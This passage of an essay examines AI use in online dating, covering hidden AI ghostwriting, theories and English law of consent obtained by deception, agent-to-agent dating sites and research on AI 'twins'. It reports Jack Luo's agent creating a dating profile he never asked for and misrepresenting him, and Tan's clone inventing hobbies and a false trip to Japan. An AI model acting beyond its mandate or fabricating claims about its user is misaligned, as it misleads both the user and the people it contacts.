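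It works much less well for everyone else. By Zhadan's own figures for one version, 148 of 160 women talked to the program and never met him. Many ordinary matches also go nowhere, but both people spend time on the conversation, which gives each of them a reason not to start hundreds more. The program removed that reason for Zhadan, while the women still spent as much time as before. If everyone did the same, Emilia would have even more messages to get through and would need her chatbot even more.

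A faster meeting also doesn't depend on secrecy, since a program that said it was arranging dates for Zhadan could have suggested coffee just as quickly. Some women would have unmatched him at once, which would have saved them the most time.

McKeever and Brunning want the apps to be more open about how they work and to make dating calmer, so that people feel less pressure to banter brilliantly. When Gizmodo asked Tinder about Zhadan, a spokesperson pointed to its parent company's AI principles, which don't explicitly ban such programs. Limiting how many conversations one account can hold at a time would address the problem of scale more directly. It would hardly affect people who write their own messages, since few of them can keep up with thirty matches at once.

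## Consent to a date, sex or marriage after a hidden stand-in

Most of the women who talked to Zhadan's program never met him and lost only some time. They would have had a stronger complaint if its messages had led them to sleep with him. Alexandra Jones's October 2025 Guardian article on chatfishing, *‘I realised I’d been ChatGPT-ed into bed’*, includes Rachel, a 36-year-old business owner who had felt a real connection with a man on a dating app. The two had written to each other on Hinge for weeks, about childhood trauma and attachment styles as well as lighter things, according to VICE's *Is Your Dating App Match Real, or an AI Proxy?*. In person he was "blank". Newser's *How AI-Flavored Flirting Is Changing Online Dating* (2025) reports that she came to suspect she had been "ChatGPT-ed into bed".

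Rachel's suspicion may have been wrong, since plenty of people write better than they talk. Nobody forced her, and she slept with the same man she had agreed to meet. If she was right, philosophers and courts disagree about whether someone in her position has consented.

### Dougherty's argument

*Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty 2013) argues in three steps against what it calls the Lenient Thesis. This is the common view that lying to get someone into bed is sleazy but not gravely wrong, unless the lie is extreme, such as impersonating a husband.

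1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their valid consent.
2. Anyone who deceives another person into sex has sex without that person's valid consent.
3. So it is seriously wrong to deceive someone into sex.

Consent is valid if it gives the other person permission, so that the act doesn't violate a right. Dougherty also uses "deceiving someone into sex" only for deception that hides a deal-breaker. If Rachel would have been disappointed to hear about ChatGPT but would still have slept with the man, her consent was valid.

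Dougherty uses an example to answer philosophers who would explain the wrong in the first step by the harm it does. A man has sex with a comatose patient, causes no injury and is never found out. The patient suffers no pain or distress, yet the act is still seriously wrong, and Dougherty thinks the lack of consent best explains why.

Dougherty gives three arguments for the second step, which is more controversial. In his example, Victoria is a hippie who will sleep only with someone who shares her love of nature and peace. Chloe, a soldier who values animals mainly as food, pretends to be an animal-loving humanitarian, and Victoria sleeps with her. People who think Victoria consented usually treat a partner's job as a side issue. Dougherty replies that it is up to Victoria what matters in her own sex life, so nobody else is entitled to rank her reasons for her.

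He then compares consenting to sex with agreeing to let a dog into a flat. Aisha knows that her friend loathes Chihuahuas, so she says her Chihuahua is a Great Dane, and her friend gives her the key. The friend agreed to admit a dog, but not that dog, so Aisha has in effect trespassed.

His last argument is that people give up only the rights they intend to give up, and that these intentions have unstated limits. For example, someone who lets a friend bring a dog over doesn't intend to let in a rabid one, even if they never think about rabies.

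Dougherty accepts that some deception in courtship is harmless or even welcome. Owen can pretend to be calmer than he is, but he must then put off sex until he is fairly confident that the false belief isn't one of Katie's reasons for agreeing. The same would apply if he passed off a joke from ChatGPT as his own.

A hidden stand-in can deceive a dater even if many daters now expect AI. Scientific American cites a 2025 study by the security company Norton in which six in ten dating app users believed they had come across AI-written conversations. But Dougherty argues that a trick deceives anyone it fools, however common it is. If everyone in a bar lies and everyone knows it, there is no deception, because the regulars aren't fooled.

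### Strong and weak deal-breakers

Neil Manson, another philosopher, thinks that Dougherty ignores how much deal-breakers differ in strength. In *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex* (2017), he imagines a woman who doesn't want to sleep with older men. A man dyes his hair to look younger, and she finds him witty and attractive. She would have refused if she had known his age, but she might easily have changed her mind. Another woman would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion. A man lies to her about his religion, and nothing would have persuaded her to sleep with him if she had known the truth.

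Manson compares lies to threats. A mild threat may change someone's decision without making it involuntary, whereas a gun to the head makes it involuntary. On the theory he defends, a lie likewise invalidates consent only if it hides a strong enough deal-breaker. He admits that someone still has to specify how strong is strong enough. He suggests that a partner's hair colour or job will be a weak deal-breaker for most people.

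He also distinguishes consent to a particular person from consent to a type of person. A patient who agrees to surgery agrees to any suitable surgeon, so an unqualified colleague who operates does so without consent. But suppose a woman sees Bob, a well-paid professor of logic, in shabby clothes on the street, assumes he is homeless and leaves out a parcel of warm clothes with his name on it. Bob may still take the parcel, because she gave it to him in particular rather than to any homeless person. Consent to sex is usually also consent to a particular person. Rachel believed the man was perceptive, but she agreed to sleep with him, and he is the man she slept with.

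In the parcel example, Bob didn't deceive anyone. If he had dressed in rags to get the clothes, most people would say he had obtained them by fraud. The example therefore shows that consent can be valid despite a mistaken assumption, but not whether it is still valid when the other person caused the mistake on purpose.

### Consent and control

Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, think that Dougherty reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. On his account of intentions, a hidden deal-breaker invalidates consent even if nobody lied about it. Two people who have just met almost certainly have a hidden deal-breaker between them, such as how one of them voted or whether he washed his hands. They would need at least an hour of questions before they could safely rely on each other's consent to sex. Dougherty says that people who are reasonably ignorant of a deal-breaker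 are blameless, but Bromwich and Millum reply that people can't claim this excuse if they knew there was probably a deal-breaker and didn't check.

His account also makes the validity of consent depend on how people feel later. If a woman learned that her lover was married and found that she no longer cared, her invalid consent would become valid after the fact. Vyalshakaeva's acceptance of Zhadan's program would likewise make her earlier consent valid.

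Bromwich and Millum instead say the wrong lies in controlling another person's decision. Suppose a woman asks a man for $50 for child refugees but plans to keep it. She knows he would refuse if he knew the truth, so by hiding it she controls his decision as surely as if she had blackmailed him. Consent to sex fails in the same way when someone lies about a fact that they have reason to think will decide whether the other person agrees. Silence can have the same effect if it implies something false, as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one.

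This also gives them an answer to Manson. If a lie changes a woman's decision, the liar has just as much control over her whether she would have minded the truth slightly or a great deal. If he tells her that it wouldn't have mattered had her life gone a little differently, she can reply, "But you deceived me into sex in this world!"

Their account suits hidden AI use best of the three, because it depends on what the principal knew and did. Owen can be expected not to lie about something Katie has told him would make her refuse him, even though he can't be expected to guess every reason she might have.

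### Where the principle leads

In *The Riddle of Rape-by-Deception and the Myth of Sexual Autonomy*, the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld (2013) accepts much of Dougherty's logic but draws the opposite conclusion. He points out that someone who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader commits trespass, and that a man who touches a woman while posing as a doctor commits battery. In most areas of American law, consent obtained by fraud doesn't count. If rape is sex without consent, then sex obtained by a lie ought to be rape, yet American courts generally reject this. A court in Jerusalem, however, convicted a man of rape in 2010 for posing as a Jewish bachelor who wanted a serious relationship.

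Rubenfeld thinks treating sex by deception as rape has absurd consequences. If a man of 25 sleeps with a girl of 17 only because she told him she was 18, he may be guilty of statutory rape and she of rape by deception. Make-up and hair dye mislead people too. Rubenfeld therefore rejects the idea that the law should protect sexual autonomy, the right to decide with whom and on what terms to have sex. He argues that rape, like slavery and torture, violates "self-possession", a person's basic physical control over their own body, and that being lied to doesn't take away that control.

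*No Way Around Consent* (2013), Dougherty's reply to Rubenfeld, discusses Raymond Mitchell, who telephoned women, pretended to be their partners and persuaded them to wait for him in bed blindfolded. The women kept physical control of their bodies, so on Rubenfeld's principle Mitchell did nothing that rape law should punish. Dougherty considers this result worse than having to treat everyday lies as serious. He reluctantly accepts that even a lie about having gone to Yale could be a serious offence if the other person's decision to have sex depended on it, though he would prefer not to call it rape and worries about how anyone would prove it. Wearing make-up would remain lawful if it made no difference to the decision. He adds that concealing something isn't always deceiving someone, and that people have a right to some privacy.

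### How English law draws the line

Under section 74 of England's Sexual Offences Act 2003, a person consents if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. Section 76 lists two kinds of deception that always rule out consent: deceiving the person about the nature or purpose of the act, and impersonating someone they know personally. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *R v BVA* (2025) that judges read section 76 narrowly. A lie outside section 76 can still rule out consent under section 74, but the courts have accepted this only for some lies.

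The leading case on a false identity, the High Court's *Monica v DPP* (2018), involves an undercover police officer. In 1997 an environmental activist known as Monica had a six-month relationship with "Jim Sutton", who was really Andrew Boyling, an officer sent to infiltrate her protest movement. She learned this only in 2011 and said she would never have slept with him had she known. The judgment records that prosecutors thought a jury would probably believe her, but still declined to charge him with rape. In their view, the relationship rested on real mutual attraction, and his pretence was not of a kind that could defeat consent.

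The court refused to overturn that decision. Under the resulting test, given in Casemine's *R v BVA*, a deception defeats consent only if it is closely connected with the nature, purpose or performance of the sexual act, and not just with the broad circumstances. Two years later the Court of Appeal applied this test to the case of a man named Lawrance, who had met a woman on a dating website. 2 Hare Court's *R. v Lawrance* (2020) explains that he falsely told her he had had a vasectomy, and that she checked again when they met, before they had sex. The judges quashed his rape convictions because the lie affected the risks of sex and not the act itself, even though she would have refused but for the lie.

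Other rulings are hard to fit into one pattern. Removing a condom against a partner's wishes can defeat consent, as can deception about gender and, since the 2025 case, secret filming that is integral to the act. Failing to disclose HIV does not defeat consent, although someone who infects a partner may still be guilty of causing harm. Park Square Barristers comment that Lawrance gives no real guidance on which deceptions defeat consent. Dougherty's argument about Victoria applies here too. A woman who asks twice about a vasectomy has made clear that it matters to her, but the court decided that the vasectomy was only part of the circumstances.

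Using a hidden AI writer is almost certainly lawful. A false name, job and set of political beliefs didn't invalidate Monica's consent, so a few weeks of sympathetic messages written by an AI wouldn't invalidate Rachel's. It would make little legal difference if she had asked the man outright and he had lied, since Lawrance also lied in answer to a direct question. Section 76 doesn't help her either, because the man she slept with wasn't impersonating anyone.

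The law is less certain if the sex takes place online. In R v Devonald (2008), a 37-year-old man posed as a young girl and got someone to masturbate on the internet. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could find the victim had been deceived about the purpose of the act, because he thought it was for the girl's pleasure. If Owen's system exchanged sexual messages with Katie while he was at the cinema, she could make a similar argument, since Owen wasn't there. A court might still reject it, because judges now read section 76 narrowly.

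### Manta's proposals and her view of AI

Irina Manta, an American law professor, proposed in her 2019 article *Tinder Lies* that people who had sex because of a material lie on a dating app should be able to sue for modest damages in a small-claims court. This would avoid some of what troubled Rubenfeld, because nobody would go to jail for lying about their age. The app's messages would also be evidence of what the liar said, but they wouldn't show that ChatGPT had written them, so a claim over a hidden AI writer would be harder to prove.

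In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Role and Ethics of AI Use in Online Dating*, Manta sees little wrong with using AI to learn how to be a better partner. She suggests that users ask themselves whether they will fail to live up to their messages in person, and whether the other person would be frustrated to learn how much AI they had used. She thinks it is clearly unethical to use AI to hide a known deal-breaker, which the legal scholar Jill Hasday calls "linchpin deception". Like Bromwich and Millum, she is concerned with what the deceiver knows.

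Jennie Young, who analyses the language of dating profiles, advises women to reject men who give orders in their profiles or messages, because this may be an early sign of controlling behaviour. Manta warns that a predator could use AI to remove such signs, so a woman who would have refused him for her own safety would lose that warning. Manta recommends a phone or video call before meeting.

A second post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on "Chatfishing" on Dating Apps and in Texting*, discusses Jamil, another man in the Guardian article. He was copying and pasting from ChatGPT when a match told him about a death in her family. The reply he pasted said that this must be very difficult and thanked her for trusting him. When they met, she told him how supportive he had been. He felt bad and tried to write to her himself after that, but he didn't tell her he had used ChatGPT.

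Manta thinks the man's motive matters, and that most people would at least tolerate his using AI in a good-faith attempt to find the right tone, but not out of laziness. That seems right but incomplete, because the woman couldn't see his motive, and he let her credit him with the words either way.

### What the deal-breaker is

A person who objects to a hidden AI writer may object to any of several facts, and can learn one without learning the others.

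The objection may be to the AI itself. This seems to be Clara Sullivan's objection, since she wouldn't answer a match she knew was sending AI-written messages. The objection can't usually be to someone else doing the typing, because hardly anyone would mind if Owen broke his wrist and dictated his messages to a friend. But on Dougherty's view, Sullivan doesn't have to justify her objection to anybody.

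Rachel's complaint seems to have been that the man couldn't talk like his messages. She would have been just as let down if he had copied them from a novel, and not let down at all if he were equally perceptive in person and used ChatGPT to save time. A date gives her a chance to find out what he is like in person. If she noticed over dinner that he was dull and went home with him anyway, his dullness wasn't a deal-breaker. But she may have blamed nerves because the messages had convinced her that there was more to him, in which case the messages were still affecting her decision.

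It is harder to discover over dinner whether a man who used ChatGPT to write his messages was really interested. Dougherty counts even a false "I like you" as a deception that can invalidate consent, because a partner's feelings are part of the encounter. The use of ChatGPT is only indirectly relevant here, since a shy man who tells it exactly what he feels and checks the result has told his date the truth. If a man is insincere, admitting that he used ChatGPT isn't enough, because he would also have to admit that he isn't interested.

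### From a chat to a marriage

Suppose Owen doesn't stop at the joke about the boots, but spends three weeks pasting Katie's messages into ChatGPT and sending back whatever it suggests. He does like her. She would stop writing if she knew, but she hasn't said so. She tells him about her father's illness, and they meet for dinner. Over dessert she says she could never sleep with a man who let a bot write to her, and he tells her he wrote every word. They sleep together that night. Two years later they marry. He still hasn't told her, and she would have called off the wedding if he had.

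The table applies each theory to what Katie agrees to. The last column covers only sexual offences in England.

| Katie agrees to | Dougherty | Manson | Bromwich and Millum | English law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Consent fails, but the wrong is small | Valid unless she objects very strongly | Valid, if Owen has no reason to think AI would decide it | No offence |
| Tell Owen a secret | Fails | Valid for Owen, not for anyone else | Valid for Owen, on the same condition | No offence |
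| Have dinner | Fails, but the wrong is small | Valid unless she objects very strongly | Valid, on the same condition | No offence |
| Have sex | Fails, and the wrong is serious | Depends on how strongly she objects | Fails, because he lied about a known deal-breaker | Consent stands |
| Marry | Fails | Depends on how strongly she objects | Fails | No offence |

Dougherty wrote about sex, so the other entries in his column extend his reasoning. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, thinks the principle becomes most troubling when it is extended this way. It would invalidate consent wherever a deception hid a deal-breaker, even though small deceptions help people get along. Part of the answer is that some rights matter more than others. Katie's right to choose whom she sleeps with matters far more than her right to choose whom she swaps jokes with, so Owen wrongs her at most slightly by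 getting a chat this way. It is more natural to say that he wasted her time than that she didn't consent to the chat.

Katie told Owen a secret about her father, and he passed it on to a software company, which raises a separate problem. In a similar example from Manson, a woman leaves a note telling her flatmate to take her canoe, and somebody else takes it. How strongly she would have objected doesn't matter, because she gave permission only to her flatmate. So even someone whose theory excuses most lies about sex can conclude that Owen went beyond what Katie allowed.

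At dinner Katie can judge for herself whether he is funny, but she can't as easily check whether he cared about her father, because she thinks she already has written evidence that he did.

For Bromwich and Millum, the lie over dessert settles the question of consent at the next stage. Without the lie, their answer is less clear. Match Group's British survey found that many singles would object to a hidden stand-in, though Owen might say he can't infer Katie's view from that. But by Dougherty's standard he would be taking a large risk of having sex without her consent, and he could remove that risk by telling her in one sentence. It doesn't help him much that nobody can check for every deal-breaker, because this one is common and he already knows he used a stand-in.

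Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, offer another way to defend Katie's consent. They hold that a deceived person may give valid consent, but to a different act from the one that happens. What someone has agreed to depends partly on the conventional meaning of the words, so secretly removing a condom changes the act, but a white lie doesn't. Agreeing to sleep with Owen doesn't ordinarily mean agreeing to sleep with someone who writes his own messages. But given what she said at dinner, Katie could argue that this time it did.

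By the wedding, Katie has spent two years with Owen himself, and most of her reasons for marrying him have nothing to do with Hinge. A church court would probably uphold the marriage, since under canon law deceit invalidates a marriage only if it concerns something that could gravely disturb married life. Dougherty's principle is stricter. As long as Katie would refuse Owen if she knew about the stand-in, he repeats the original wrong each night they spend together. Once she would no longer mind, her consent is valid, but Owen can't find out whether that has happened without telling her.

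## MoltMatch and agents that date other agents

Katie couldn't object to Owen's use of ChatGPT because she didn't know about it. MoltMatch is openly a dating site where AI agents flirt with each other for their users. But AFP's *Hot bots*, a news report from February 2026, describes two people who appeared on the site without agreeing to it.

### OpenClaw and the two MoltMatch sites

MoltMatch grew out of OpenClaw, an AI agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. OpenClaw's earlier names included Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to *Agents Unleashed*. A user downloads OpenClaw, connects it to an AI model such as ChatGPT and gives it instructions over WhatsApp or Telegram. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent has its own files and memory and keeps running when nobody is talking to it. It can therefore act on an instruction long after the user has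 stopped thinking about it.

OpenClaw agents also had their own Reddit-like forum, Moltbook, where they posted messages to each other. As Moltbook became famous, programmers built an experimental dating site for agents, Moltmatch.com. A company called Nectar AI then made its own version, Moltmatch.xyz, where agents could swipe, match, send messages and tip.

### Jack Luo's agent

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up OpenClaw as an assistant and wanted to see what it could do. He told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. The assistant made him a MoltMatch profile and began screening potential dates, which he hadn't expected. The profile presented him as a man who would build someone a custom AI tool and then take them on a midnight ride to see the city lights. Luo, who hadn't had a match, told AFP that he was looking for love but that the profile "doesn't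 really show who I actually am, authentically".

Luo's instruction, read literally, covers MoltMatch because it is a platform, but a human assistant would probably have checked with him before telling strangers that he was single. Requiring a special mandate, like the one a proxy needs at a Catholic wedding, would have ruled out the profile.

Luo's agent guessed correctly that he wanted a partner, just as Zhadan's program guessed correctly that Vyalshakaeva wanted a wedding. But Zhadan's program only made a suggestion, which he could have ignored, while Luo's agent acted on its guess. If Luo had had a girlfriend, she might have found the profile before he did.

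Anyone who matched with Luo would have known that software was writing, but would have assumed that he had asked it to. Christian's case was the opposite, because he had approved of Cyrano's help but Roxane didn't know about it. On Ludwig's account, Luo's agent couldn't commit him even to meeting for coffee, because he hadn't authorised it to speak for him. People therefore need to be told that they are dealing with an agent, and they need some assurance that its user knows what it is doing.

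David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, asked AFP whether an agent misbehaves because of poor design or because its user told it to. Luo's case involves some of both, since he gave a vague order and the agent decided the rest itself. He took a risk, but the agent could have checked with him in one WhatsApp message. Most of the fault seems to lie with a design that let it go ahead without asking.

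### June Chong's photographs

The third "most wanted" profile on Moltmatch.xyz was "June Wu", with nine matches. The photographs showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, who told AFP that she had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She found the discovery "really shocking", felt vulnerable and wanted the profile taken down.

Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's pictures, which would mean the agent did the flirting but didn't choose the pictures.

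Chong was neither a principal nor a recipient. Clearer instructions would have helped Luo but not Chong, because whoever set up the profile presumably wanted her face on it. She had agreed to nothing, whereas the Colombian model whose pictures appeared on dating sites had at least sold them for a profile. Anyone whose agent matched with "June Wu" could be deceived too. Even if they knew that software wrote the messages, they could still believe that the woman in the pictures wanted to meet someone.

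Chong also had less power to fix the problem. Luo could tell his own agent to delete the profile, but she had to rely on the companies, and none of Nectar AI, Moltmatch.xyz and X replied to AFP. To protect her, the site would have had to check that the person in the photographs owned the account, which a linked X account does not prove.

### Volar, Bumble and Grindr

Dating companies were deliberately testing the same idea well before MoltMatch. In *Are A.I. Clones the Future of Dating?*, Tan (2024), a single 26-year-old reporter in San Francisco, describes trying the dating app Volar. His clone could message hundreds of profiles a week, and it went on "first dates" with other users' clones that he could look in on. Volar shut down in September 2024 after failing to raise more money.

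In May 2024 Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of the dating app Bumble, suggested that a user's AI "dating concierge" could date other people's concierges. It would scan all of San Francisco and pick three people worth meeting, so the user wouldn't "have to talk to 600 people" (Fortune, 2024).

Bumble announced a more cautious approach in March 2026. Its assistant, Bee, interviews each user privately, and when it finds two people it considers compatible, it tells both of them why. The users then talk to each other themselves, according to The Next Web's *Bumble’s AI assistant Bee will learn what you want from a relationship* (2026). In May, Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) reported that Bee was still due later in the year. By November, Bumble had agreed to a $1.3 billion sale, after going public in 2021 at a valuation of around $14 billion, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates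 (Nov 2026)* (2026).

Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, has stayed closer to the original idea. Its chatbot at first tracked a user's favourite matches and suggested places for a date. The digital rights group EFF reports that Grindr plans to have it message other AI agents and book restaurants without human involvement.

The larger services of 2026 mostly work like Bee, with one matchmaker and no conversation between agents. Amata, in New York, arranges about 2,000 first dates a month. Users who accept a pairing buy a $20 "date token", and the app plans the date. On Wavelength, an Indian app, an AI voice describes a match before the user sees any photos.

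Services where agents actually date each other are much smaller. ClawKit's *moltmyheart* is an OpenClaw add-on that lets an agent create a profile, swipe and message other agents to find a match for "your human". AFK.Love launched on Valentine's Day 2026 and promised that agents would date thousands of others, and that their users would meet only if the score reached 99%. Product Hunt's *AFK.Love* (2026), a listing on a site for new products, shows two followers.

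### How two agents decide whether their users should meet

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in detail how their own matching platform works in *Cognibit*. Each user has a "twin", an agent that imitates them. Suppose Owen and Katie had both joined before they saw each other on Hinge.

1. The system rules out people who live too far from Owen, are at a different stage of life or don't fit his preferences.
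2. It scores the profiles in a pool of about 200 candidates. Similar personality counts for 60% of this score and shared interests for 25%, with the rest going to variety and to detailed profiles. The top 20 go through.
3. Owen's twin has a three-turn conversation with each of the 20 twins. For each message, a language model first works out what the other twin meant and then writes a reply to suit its user's personality.
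4. The system rates each conversation. The rating makes up 30% of the final score, and the profile score makes up 70%.
5. Owen sees the five people with the highest scores and decides whom to contact.

If Katie's profile scores 0.7 and her twin's conversation with Owen's scores 0.9, her total is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76. A woman with a profile score of 0.8 and a conversation score of 0.5 gets 0.71, so the conversation moves Katie ahead of her. If Katie's profile had ranked 21st, there would have been no conversation between the twins.

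*Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) uses a separate model as a "love observer", which reads the simulated date and rates it three times, once from each person's point of view and once as an outsider. A formula fitted to the decisions of real speed daters then combines the ratings.

### Whether simulated conversations predict real ones

Shang and colleagues tested their observer on records of real speed dates. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a method finds more of the real matches and predicts fewer false ones. The observer scored 0.67 and an ordinary statistical method scored 0.66, so simulating the date barely improved the predictions. The team also simulated crises, such as conflicts over careers, to predict which couples would divorce, but the ordinary method did better there, scoring 0.95 to the simulation's 0.90.

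Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported better results in *CogniPair*. They built 551 agents from Columbia University's speed-dating data and say the agents predicted matches with 77.8% accuracy. People agreed with the choices of agents modelled on them 74% of the time. But the same data supplied both the agents' personalities and the match outcomes used to test them. Accuracy can also be misleading, because a program that always predicts no match will usually be right if few dates end in one.

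Many of the same researchers ran a stricter test in November 2026. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other, from 1 to 7. The researchers built AI twins of 710 people from those people's other calls, had each of the 355 pairs of twins meet four times, and asked every twin how much it liked its partner. They then compared the twins' answers with the real people's ratings.

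The correlation was 0.277, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Questionnaires alone gave 0.242. When the same AI model read the transcript of the real call, the correlation was only 0.321, so the simulated conversation gave the model most of the predictive information it could get from the real one. A formula that combined questionnaires with people's ratings of earlier partners gave a slightly higher correlation still, at 0.330. If the scores follow a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.277 would rank the better of two randomly chosen pairs first about six times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing.

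The twins were worse at judging for one particular person. Even after reading the real conversation, they correctly picked which of the two people had liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs. They also rated partners more harshly, giving them about 4.4 on average, compared with 6.0 from people. Making the twins talk more like their users didn't improve their predictions in the planned test and made them worse in a later one, partly because the altered twins kept repeating whole sentences. A clone that sounds exactly like Owen may therefore be no better at choosing for him.

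These people were chatting with strangers and weren't looking for a partner. There is much less evidence about couples who meet through their twins. In a two-week pilot of an earlier version of Cognibit, 8 of the 20 paid participants had a total of 18 in-person meetings, a third of which went badly. The researchers didn't follow the relationships any further. In older speed-dating research that Ye and colleagues cite, attraction depended mostly on the particular pair, and nothing people had reported about themselves beforehand could predict this pair-specific attraction. That is a good reason to try simulating the conversation, but the twins are themselves based largely on what people report about themselves.

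### The case for letting agents go first

Nicole Ellison, a professor at the University of Michigan, calls online dating "a form of labor" and understands why people want to outsource it (Hindi, 2026). Zhadan's program did his share of that labor, but the women still had to do theirs. If both people use agents, neither spends an evening on a conversation that leads nowhere, which largely removes the main objection to his program. The Conversation suggests that most swipes depend on the first photograph, and an agent can also look beyond it.

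Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco, told the Associated Press that she is comfortable starting conversations in person but finds it hard on apps. She thinks AI makes dating more efficient but that chemistry will always be "analog". An agent that handled only the introduction would suit her. Ye and colleagues think twins could also help people with social anxiety or limited mobility, who could preview a first conversation before deciding whether to have it. Agents would also spare shy people some rejections, since nobody has to read a refusal that one agent gives another.

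The pilot gives these hopes only weak support. Participants cut their time on ordinary dating and social apps from 97 minutes a day to 14, but their total time on all the platforms, including the new one, rose to 141 minutes. The new platform included a game in which users captured territory around the city, so the increase may not be due to the twins, but the pilot gives no evidence that they save time. Changes in loneliness and anxiety were too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

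### What people can still object to when everyone knows

Tan's clone on Volar had favourite coffee shops and hobbies that he hadn't given it, and it loved the Beatles. When asked about books, it said he read only tech articles. After he retrained it on some of his favourite novels, it falsely told another clone that he had recently been to Japan. He suspected that it got the idea from the novelist Haruki Murakami.

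Tan didn't intend anyone to believe in the trip, so he wasn't being deceptive, but the person at the other end would have been just as wrong about him as if he had lied. In *Is Authentic Dating Possible?*, published in Contexts, the sociology student Giora Ashkenazi answers worries of this kind by arguing that people have always performed for each other and that a dating profile is a polished act. That is true, but a man who exaggerates his love of hiking knows that he is doing it and can stop. Tan could correct only what he read, and he was unlikely to read hundreds of conversations a week. If a service won't let agents claim anything their users haven't confirmed, the conversations will be duller, but Katie won't arrive expecting to hear about the trip to Japan.

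Private details are harder to protect. Katie told Owen about her father's illness because she had come to trust him. A twin with that information could pass it to twenty strangers' twins in a few seconds, before she had heard of any of them. She could keep it from her twin, along with anything else she wouldn't put on a public profile, but with less information about her, the twin would choose worse matches. Someone could also use an agent to question hers, for example about where she goes walking alone. Katie would find that question odd from a stranger, but her twin might answer it.

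The companies involved see the details too. The Cognibit system can send a conversation to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. The researchers ran the twins on their own computers for their study of video calls, but only because the terms for using the recordings ruled out outside services. Grindr, which built its chatbot with another company, Ex-human, says that users' data will stay on Grindr's own systems and that it will ask before training AI on their chats. EFF is wary, partly because users have sued Grindr for allegedly revealing their HIV status, and because being outed as gay is dangerous in some places.

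In December 2023, Bumble introduced AI-written opening messages in its friendship section and shared users' data with OpenAI. EFF says a pop-up kept returning until people pressed "Okay". The privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that this wasn't real consent. EFF wants companies to use private messages for AI only if the user has actively opted in. When two agents talk, both users need to opt in, because one user can't consent to what happens to the other's words.

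People whom the agents reject may never know. If the twins rank Katie sixth, Owen won't see her name. She isn't entitled to a date with him, and people on ordinary apps also reject each other without the other person knowing. But when Owen swipes past her himself, the choice at least reflects his own taste, and the November study suggests that a twin captures little of that taste. The twins' harsh scoring needn't affect a ranking, since low scores can still put people in the right order, but it matters a great deal if people can meet only when they score at least 99%.

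Mistakes could also affect the same people repeatedly. If one man dislikes Katie's jokes, the next may still like them. But if most users' twins run on the same AI model, and her twin comes across badly to it, nearly all of them may turn her down for the same reason. A service could reduce this risk by giving one of Owen's five places to somebody it would otherwise have dropped. This would help it test its filter and give Katie some chance of meeting Owen even if their twins got on badly.

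## AI-written apologies between partners

Some people have an AI system write to their partner for them, often after a quarrel. The recipient is deciding whether to forgive someone they know well, rather than whether to meet a stranger, and reads the apology to find out whether the sender understands what they did.

### Jamie and Kia

In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia, who are arguing by text. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reads the replies it suggests and sends them to her. The replies are better than anything Jamie could have written, but they match what Jamie wants to say. They win Kia over, and the quarrel ends.

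The AI only drafts the apology, which is the second level of delegation. Unlike Christian, who uses Cyrano's letters, Jamie isn't borrowing another person's feelings. Battisti still expects many readers to feel that Jamie has wronged Kia, and asks why.

The obvious explanation is that Jamie kept the use of ChatGPT secret. *Lesson 14 Authenticity*, from the online course The Bullshit Machines about language models, takes a similar view. It says that drafting an apology with AI may be acceptable, but that passing off the machine's words as one's own makes the apology less sincere.

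Battisti thinks secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had told her. He compares Jamie to a student who hides a cheat sheet in an exam. The student hides it because using it is already wrong, and putting it on the desk wouldn't make the exam fair. But the exam has a rule against cheat sheets, whereas Jamie and Kia may never have discussed ChatGPT.

Jamie may have been lazy, but some people are naturally good at making up after a fight, and nobody blames them for finding it easy. Jamie may also have put a lot of work into using ChatGPT, and using it doesn't have to mean that Jamie lacks commitment to the relationship. A person who worries about saying the wrong thing and looks for help may care more than one who avoids every argument.

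Battisti is right that an apology can be easy or involve help without being wrong, but ease and help affect what Kia can learn from it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) treats a sincere apology as evidence that someone understands what happened and how it hurt the other person, and has made an effort to think about it. A heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so does an accurate one that seems offhand. A thoughtful apology, like a tailored job application, is weaker evidence once ChatGPT can work out why Kia is upset and write the apology in seconds.

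The same paper cites a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere and were less likely to forgive when the sender had relied heavily on AI. Using AI to correct spelling or grammar did not have these effects.

### Second-person authenticity

People often call someone authentic for being true to themselves. That standard is little use to Kia. She can't inspect Jamie's true self, if there is such a thing, so she can hardly complain that a message doesn't match it. Battisti proposes a standard that she can apply, which he calls second-person authenticity. An act has to meet two conditions:

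1. The person performs the act themselves, including the thinking and feeling needed to bring it about.
2. The act is consistent with the character they have shown their partner in the relationship.

Someone who is usually sober may drink too much one evening and make inappropriate jokes to their partner. The jokes are the drinker's own, but the partner doesn't recognise the person she knows in them.

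People can still change. Battisti imagines Anthony, a shy man who takes acting classes and becomes more outgoing. His partner, Tamara, can go on recognising him, either because the change is gradual or because she can see why he wanted it. She should also judge him by how he has behaved with her, not by her romantic picture of him.

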